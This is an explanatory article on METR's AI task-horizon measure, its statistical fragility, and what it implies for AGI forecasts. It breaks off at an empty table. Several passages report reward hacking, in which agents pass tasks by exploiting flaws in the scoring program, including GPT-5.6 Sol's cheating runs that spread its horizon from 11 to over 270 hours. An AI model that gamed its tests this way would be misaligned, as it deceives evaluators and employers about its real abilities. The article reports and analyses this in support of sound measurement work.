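# AI task-horizon checkpoints for 2026 to 2028 and how far they should move AGI forecasts

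## What a task horizon measures and what the two camps dispute

A task horizon expresses an AI agent's ability as a length of human working time. An agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a command line. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which its estimated chance of success is 80%.

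The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced it and found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since fallen to about four months. Extrapolations of this trend now play a large part in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Many people at the AI companies expect AGI within a few years, while forecasters with strong records on other subjects mostly expect it decades from now.

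### From human times to a fitted curve

METR needs tasks of very different lengths, and the time a person takes to do each one. The original suite had 170 tasks, all of which a computer can score. In one of the shortest, a person takes three seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a piece of financial software run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

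METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They discarded the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful ones, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Co-author David Rein said in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that they chose this method because some people take far longer than others and would dominate an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human times.

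These times are rough. METR (2026) calculated in a March post on its modelling assumptions that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

The agent then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task yields a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve common in statistics, to the results:

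$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In this formula, *p* is the agent's predicted chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. METR fits *h* and *β* by finding the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no single family determines the result.

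The horizon at any other success rate follows from the same two numbers:

$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \text{80\% horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A small example with invented numbers shows the fit at work. Suppose an agent makes eight runs at each of five equally weighted tasks.

| Human time for the task | Successes in 8 runs (invented) | Success rate on the fitted curve |
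|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 8 | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 83% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 17% |
| 32 hours | 0 | 4% |

The best fit has *h* at two hours and *β* at about 1.15 (with natural logarithms). The 50% horizon is therefore two hours, and the 80% horizon is two hours multiplied by (1/4)^(1/1.15), or about 36 minutes.

If the agent fails one of its eight runs at the easiest task and nothing else changes, the 50% horizon drops to about 99 minutes and the 80% horizon to under 22 minutes. Changing one result out of forty cuts the 80% figure by two-fifths because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it has to flatten along its whole length to fit that failure.

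Real measurements show the same sensitivity. When METR refitted the curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every run at tasks under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the success rates it predicted for long tasks, where the suite had few tasks to constrain the fit.

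A good fit therefore needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it passes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, and METR's 95% confidence interval for its task horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out.

Human completion time may also not be the right measure of difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, observed that solving a separable differential equation seems harder than multiplying two-digit numbers, even though it may take no longer for people who know how. Rein accepted the point and said that METR wants to factor out expertise. He argued that models already answer questions very few people can but still struggle with errands, so task length may capture something closer to the ability to carry out a long series of actions, though he called this speculative.

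Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the time-horizon scale statistically on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it follows the logarithm of time fairly closely. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Some of the past growth in horizons may therefore have required less improvement in AI ability than it suggests. They found no sign of a similar flat stretch at the task lengths that matter for the next few years, but the suite has few tasks of those lengths.

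### Common misreadings

METR has put considerable effort into correcting misreadings of its work. In January 2026 it published a list of limitations written by one of the paper's main authors (METR, 2026). Its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers many of the same questions.

The hours in a task horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. The most common mistake is to read them as the time an agent can run on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Short, separate tasks also don't add up to a long horizon, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. The long tasks METR has in mind are ones like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

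The professionals METR timed were also new to each task and had roughly the same instructions as the agent, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about 27 to 96 minutes.

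A third misreading is to apply the number to all intellectual work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein said this is because METR worries most about dangers that depend on those skills, AI developers concentrate on them, and a program can check the answers. When METR applied the method elsewhere, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. In the January list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

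Even within software, a model's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

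For a similar reason, an employer cannot simply give an agent all work shorter than its horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, according to the January list, and METR cannot measure a 99% horizon with its present suite. It would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each length band, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. Longer horizons are also harder to interpret. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues, and METR's suite contained no task with repeated human contact. According to the list, it is unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon would replace an employee outright or only do the work under a manager's usual guidance.

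### Generalists and insiders

Generalists are forecasters chosen for their record across many subjects, such as the superforecasters who have done best in forecasting tournaments, and they need no background in AI. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys such forecasters, reported that its median superforecaster expects AGI in 2047 if it arrives before 2100. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

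Insiders are the staff of frontier AI companies and forecasters close to them who publish similarly short timelines, such as the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a typical insider's date in May 2026. The Decoder reported that he saw a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will build its own successor with no human involvement. That milestone is related to AGI but not identical to it.

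People who know AI are on both sides of this dispute. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts was 2050 on the same terms, slightly later than the superforecasters' median. Academic experts on such a panel are not insiders, because they do not work at a frontier company and their published dates are not short.

Insiders do have information that others lack. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check those conclusions.

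A published horizon appeals as a common test in large part because anyone can consult it. Each figure also has a date, and one camp has already committed itself to extrapolating from these figures. The AI Futures Project called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a remark that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph* to dispute it. If doubling continues, the insiders' models predict particular horizons for particular months, and a measurement can contradict those predictions.

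There is more disagreement about what the measurement would prove. Witkin argues that it is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, accepts that the benchmark records benchmark performance. But he argues, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI, that the length of task AI can manage is far shorter in real research than on the benchmark and has grown more slowly. Even if the trend continued to the end of 2028, both critics could still doubt that AGI was near.

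The insiders' dates depend on more than the trend. In the AI Futures Project's model, one parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to METR, changing that parameter alone can move the model's date for the first automated coder, an AI able to take over the coding work of an AI company, from 2028 to 2050. The two camps could therefore agree on every horizon measured so far and still give dates decades apart. A checkpoint is direct evidence about whether the growth continues, but only indirect evidence about whether long horizons on tidy tasks lead to AGI.

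### What a fair checkpoint must fix in advance

A checkpoint states a horizon and the conditions for measuring it before anyone knows the result. This is particularly important for METR's chart because, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and investors search it for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up, or simply for confirmation of what they already believed. If the horizon and conditions weren't set in advance, each camp could choose the reading that suits it.

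Changing the task suite can move a measured horizon as much as changing the model. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a handful of tasks. The January 2026 suite, TH1.1, is also becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. METR (2026) acknowledged when it released the suite that it had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do, and METR now treats any TH1.1 value above 16 hours as unreliable.

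METR has since moved to a new task suite, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on it in November, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes its tasks as far longer than the old ones and partly more open-ended. A checkpoint should name the suite, or both sides could argue over which one counts. It should also name the version of the fit, because METR's correction of a calculation error in March 2026 cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

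A task horizon also needs a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a gap of two to two and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, substituting one for the other would move a forecast eight to ten months earlier or later.

Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide which results to change. A checkpoint needs a rule, set in advance, for whether such runs count as failures, count as successes or are dropped from the data, because a model that cheats often could have very different horizons under the three options.

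A checkpoint for the end of 2026 can reasonably require a model's release by 31 December and allow some months for the result. METR plots a model at the date its developer announced it, but the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and publication can come much later. METR never measures some models, and in August 2026 its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent releases without a measurement. If no result appears, the checkpoint is neither met nor missed, and its absence should not count as evidence of a slowdown.

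Finally, the terms must specify whether unreleased models count. METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public, while the companies keep stronger models to themselves. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's internal test scores included three models better than any available to the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi argues that one can still defend the view that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but only if the internal models are left out. Public models are the better choice for a test between the camps because generalists can check the result, though a company may have reached a given horizon months before anyone outside can measure it.

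## Where the measured trend stands at the end of 2026

METR's TH1.1 suite does not give reliable readings above 16 hours. The longest 50% horizon METR has measured below that limit is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that METR added in May, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Estimates of the recent doubling time range from about three months to a little over four, depending on which models and tasks are included. Results on METR's newer suite, TH2, do not simply continue the older series.

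### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The 50% horizons below, through Claude Opus 4.5, come from the figures METR released with TH1.1 in January 2026. The interval for Opus 4.6 is from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). "Before" and "after" refer to METR's March 2026 correction.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
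| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | – | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | – | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 20 min (old suite) | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 25 min (old suite) | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 27 min (old suite) | before |
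| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | just over 1 h | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | by May 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range | about 3 to 4 h | after |

GPT-5's horizon here is 55% longer than the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR first published, because the earlier figure used the original suite, TH1, and this one uses TH1.1.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in curve fitting that discourages extreme parameter values. A 20% cut, the largest to any recent horizon, would lower Opus 4.5's from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 4 hours 16 minutes. That is roughly a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the recent rate. If GPT-4's figure stayed the same, the average doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would rise from 151 days to 159. The correction therefore matters when comparing two neighboring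 models, one estimated before it and one after, but much less for the trend over several years.

The 80% horizons are patchier. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes for the best models before it, o3 and Claude Opus 4. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives only 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same suite. Between April and November 2025, the best 50% horizon on TH1 roughly tripled, while the best 80% horizon grew by about a third. Anyone tracking only the 80% horizon at that point could reasonably have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

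The 80% horizon then rose quickly, to just over an hour with Opus 4.6 and to three or four hours with Mythos Preview. Part of the jump between these two models may come from how the curve was fitted. Without its failures on very easy tasks, Opus 4.6 would have had an 80% horizon of more than two hours, and the increase to Mythos Preview might have been one doubling or less. Over the year from o3 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew nine- to twelvefold, doubling about every three and a half to four months. This is only a rough check because it combines results from two task suites, but it agrees with METR's observation that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

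Some accounts put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about three hours and others at about four. The difference is about 0.4 of a doubling, or less than two months at the recent rate, and later calculations can use the range. Reaching eight hours at 80% would take one more doubling from four hours, or nearly one and a half from three. No TH1.1 result established by August 2026 put a model past that mark, so it is safer to assume that newer models have not reached it either.

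### How the doubling time depends on the window

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the record-setting horizons plotted against release date. The slope changes considerably with the year the fit starts.

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
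| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the 196 days in the TH1.1 column combines those models' old results with new ones for later models. METR also gave no interval for the window that starts in 2024. That window contains the fewest models, and the whole TH1.1 series had only 11 record-setting models in January 2026. All the figures in this table predate the March correction.

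A forecaster has good reason to prefer a recent window, because the way companies build these models has changed since 2019. But the difference between doubling times of 89 and 131 days compounds. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 300-fold at the faster rate and about 50-fold at the slower one.

Some of the speed-up between the TH1 and TH1.1 columns comes from the change in tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models are the same. GPT-5 came out 29 months after the first version of GPT-4. Between those two models, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes to 138 on TH1, doubling every 6.2 months, and from 3.5 minutes to 214 on TH1.1, doubling every 4.9 months.

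METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it regards as a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection rules. But the new suite can't account for the whole speed-up, because on TH1 alone the doubling time falls from 196 days for the full period to 109 days since 2024.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post written after the release of TH1.1, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling about every 110 days, noticeably slower than METR's figure of 89 days. The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of the companies' computing budgets. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning several times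 fairly cheaply while that spending is a small part of the budget, and this becomes much harder once it is a large part. The argument is plausible, but no measurements so far show the slowdown.

METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce wildly different predictions of where the leveling off begins. A good exponential fit through 2026 therefore shows that a slowdown hasn't begun in the measured range, but it is weak evidence about 2028 because a logistic curve far from its ceiling would have produced nearly the same points.

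### Why the latest readings are loose

Long tasks are scarce, and few of them have measured human times. TH1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31, one fewer than on the old suite, and the rest have estimated times. Across the whole suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian, experts supplied 29% of the times, either because METR had no human times or because it judged them invalid, for example when too few people succeeded. The newest models' horizons thus depend on the tasks with the least reliable human times.

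The reason is mostly cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. To keep pace with a four-month doubling time, a suite would need tasks eight times as long every year, and the cost of timing people would grow with task length.

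The measured times are also biased, in opposite directions. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR paid the people it timed $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. One bonus rewarded success in proportion to time spent, and another went to whoever finished a task fastest. METR acknowledges that this scheme pushes the times towards a lower bound. But the people were new to each task, so METR thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert would need. Multiplying every human time by the same factor would shift all the horizons together without changing the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would distort the trend. METR relies most on estimates for the long tasks.

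An agent's repeated runs on the same task usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, the agent would pass every time or fail every time in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. The actual share is 83%. Six runs by one agent on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks, and the precision of a horizon estimate depends mainly on how many varied tasks are close to it in length.

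The software used to run the tests also has some effect. When METR switched from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran several models through the same TH1 tasks on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR found statistically significant differences for o3 and GPT-4o, which did better under Vivaria, but not for the other three it compared. It concluded that the switch explains only a small share of the change between TH1 and TH1.1.

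All this affects the confidence intervals, which METR calculates by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its own data, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve each time to see how much the horizon changes. TH1.1 lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. For Opus 4.6, a few months later, the upper end was 5.5 times the central estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR says she does not take the figure of about 12 hours literally.

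The interval is wide enough to support both skeptical and enthusiastic readings of the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, a little under a year before Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every 3.2 months in between. At 5 hours, the lower end of its interval, the doubling time would be nearly 5 months, and at 66 hours, the upper end, it would be under 2.

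Overlapping intervals exaggerate the doubt about which of two models is better. They reflect how far a horizon might move with an entirely new set of tasks. But METR gives both models largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard selection affects both. It is much more certain that Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 than by how many hours.

Above 16 hours, the suite can't show where the success rate of a model as strong as Mythos Preview falls to 50%, because the longest tasks take people about 30 hours and the model fails too few of the tasks near that length. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus told forecasters who worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph that plenty of headroom remains at 80% success and even more at 95%. The 80% horizon is useful for tracking progress because, at three to four hours, it has many tasks on either side, so the suite can measure another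 doubling or so even when the 50% horizon is too long to measure. However, the refit of Opus 4.6 showed that the 80% horizon is still sensitive to stray failures on easy tasks.

### One model at 11, 71 or over 270 hours

Reward hacking adds uncertainty that more accurate measurements of human completion times would not remove. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

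The spread is so large because such runs are on long tasks, of which the suite has few. One extra success at a 20-hour task can flatten the fitted curve and push its midpoint far beyond METR's longest task, and counting the same run as a failure pulls the midpoint back. An extra success at a ten-minute task barely moves the horizon of a model that already passes nearly all tasks of that length.

The top figure is about 25 times the bottom one. That is more than four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. By comparison, the whole advance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 was a factor of 12. The two higher figures are far above the 16-hour limit, so they would be unreliable even if the model had never cheated.

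At 11 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be level with Opus 4.6, a model four months older, which could suggest a pause. At 270 hours, it would be years ahead of the long-run trend. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable because an employer gets nothing from a program that only fools its tests. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, in which case the strict count understates its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore a poor starting point for any projection, and its results support neither a slowdown nor a further acceleration.

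### What the 2-to-30-minute plateau does to the speed-up

METR's fastest trend line begins in early 2024, when the best models had horizons of only a few minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis found that tasks get little harder as they lengthen from about 2 to 30 minutes. The speed-up since 2024 may therefore be partly an illusion, because models could move through that range with little improvement in ability.

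The reanalysis replaces METR's fixed relation between time and difficulty with one estimated from the data. In its simpler version, the chance *p* that AI system *j* completes a task of human time *t* follows

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Here *α* is the system's ability, *β* sets how strongly difficulty reduces success, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes *f* a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allow any smooth curve that never falls, but use the same curve for all 26 systems. A fuller version also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, since tasks of equal length can differ a lot in difficulty and related tasks tend to be hard or easy together.

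To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. Their two models did better on average than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the plateau comes mainly from pooling the systems.

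The 50% horizon is the human time at which *βf* equals *α*. Where *f* is nearly flat, a slight gain in ability therefore lengthens the horizon a lot. When a system's horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes on the new curve, its chances of success at other task lengths hardly change.

Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to match METR's published horizons as closely as possible, and the two series were almost identical, with a correlation measure (R²) of 0.996. This suggests that METR's trend does not overstate progress in 2023 and 2024. METR fits its straight line to a system's results on tasks of every length, and the plateau covers only a small part of that range. A published horizon of a few minutes for a GPT-4-era model therefore works quite well as a score of its general ability, even though it may not accurately show which tasks the model completes half the time.

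The ability scores follow the same path as METR's series, so the plateau does not explain the series' speed-up. The plateau mainly changes what a horizon in minutes means for the older models. If METR adopted the new curve, its horizon estimates for 2023 and 2024 would change, and so would doubling times fitted through them. Nguyen and Fithian do not calculate a new doubling time or dispute the exponential growth.

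The trend can also be measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose one-hour horizon is already above the plateau. The horizon grew 5.3-fold in the nine months from that model to Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.7 months. If the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left the earlier model's unchanged, the doubling time would be 4.3 months. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but the choice of curve makes little difference over this stretch because the old and new fits nearly coincide for the strongest systems. About four months is therefore a better working figure than 89 days, which comes from a window that begins on the plateau.

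The plateau also matters for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising steadily with the logarithm of time beyond about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again there, small improvements in ability would produce large jumps in horizons. If it rises unusually steeply, horizons would seem to stall while models kept improving at the same pace. A checkpoint set in weeks or months of human work could mislead in either way.

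### The November update and the move to TH2

METR had moved away from relying on TH1.1 before its November update. It had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release and evaluated it on five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. Difficult tasks like these help answer that question, but five are far too few to locate a horizon on a fitted curve.

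The 20 November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models and focuses on capabilities relevant to AI research and development. It concludes that these capabilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says performance is still improving exponentially on tasks whose results a program can check but is weaker on tasks that require judgment. Summaries of the update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

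That rate is close to the 3.7-month doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and it matches the tenfold annual growth in the LessWrong post. This agreement is some evidence that the pace of 2025 continued through 2026, especially since TH2 contains much longer tasks. But TH2's task lengths also depend on estimates of how long people would take, which are hardest to check for the longest tasks. The difference between doubling times of 3.6 and four months is also small compared with the uncertainty about the task times.

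Horizons measured on TH2 should not be added directly to the TH1.1 series. The change from TH1 to TH1.1 kept most of the tasks, yet individual models' horizons shifted by between -57% and +55%, and TH2 is a bigger change of tasks. If a model's horizon is 40 hours on TH2, part of the rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours could come from the new tasks. A clean comparison uses either two models on the same suite or one model on both suites.

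The best-supported starting point for calculations on the TH1.1 scale is still Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours, from February 2026. The later Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon of three to four hours is the most recent starting point at that level. The interval around Opus 4.6's estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, a true value of 5 hours would delay every later milestone by about five months, and 66 hours would bring each forward by nearly ten.

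## What each camp has predicted and how it has revised

In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected the best 80% horizon to double about every seven months for the rest of the year, while the AI Futures Project assumed 4 to 4.5 months. Measurements since then have been closer to the project's figure. But the project's dates for AGI and similar milestones have moved by several years, first later and then earlier, and its largest revision had little to do with task horizons.

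### What the forecasting panel expects of METR's chart

The generalists' numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since mid-2025. The panel began with 339 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to represent the US population. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

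Two of the questions were about METR's chart. Respondents predicted the longest 80% horizon any model would achieve by the end of 2026, and when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. According to the institute, the longest 80% horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median 80% horizon for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time until then | Median year for 80% success at eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
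|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 h | 6.9 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 h | 7.1 months | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Public | 3 h | 8.4 months | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

The panelists gave only the horizons and the years. The doubling times follow from those by arithmetic. About 8.4 months remained between the start of the survey and the end of the year, so for the superforecasters

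$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{8.4 \text{ months}}{\log_2(3.5/1.5)} \approx 6.9 \text{ months}.$$

METR's first published doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was also seven months, and many panelists may have used that figure because it was the best known. By the time of the survey, METR had estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. At four months per doubling, 1.5 hours would have grown to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

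The answers about eight-hour tasks imply that growth will slow after 2026. Going from 3.5 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, which would happen by September 2027 if each took seven months. The superforecasters' median was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. The wording may explain some of the delay, because "eight hours or more" could include tasks much longer than eight hours. A group's two medians may also come from different people. Even so, the experts' answers are consistent with each other only if the doubling time grows to about four times its current length, or more, after 2026.

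### The panel's AGI dates and their conditions

The institute asked about AGI's arrival indirectly, by requesting the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this will happen if it does. The system must meet the 90th-percentile standard on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, be commercially available, and cost at most five times as much to run as the human labor it replaces. A footnote to the same results sets a higher standard, describing the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such work.

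The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

People often quote 2050 and 2047 without the condition that AGI arrives this century, which makes the panel sound more confident than it was. With an 80% chance of AGI this century, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of separate answers.

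The superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts on the 2026 horizon, the eight-hour tasks and AGI, so knowledge of AI does not explain why generalists give later dates than insiders. Different definitions of AGI don't explain the gap either. The AI Futures Project's closest equivalent to AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which demands more skill than the panel's 90th percentile. The panel's definition is stricter only in requiring a price limit, a product on sale and the agreement of other panelists. Those requirements might add a few years, but hardly twenty.

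### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The project forecasts three milestones. The first is an automated coder, which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The third is top-expert-dominating AI, the project's equivalent of AGI.

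*AI 2027*, a widely known scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because AGI could arrive many years after 2027 but only a few years before it.

Forecasts then moved later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median for top-expert-dominating AI from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 in November.

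In 2026 the dates came forward again. The medians below are those of Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
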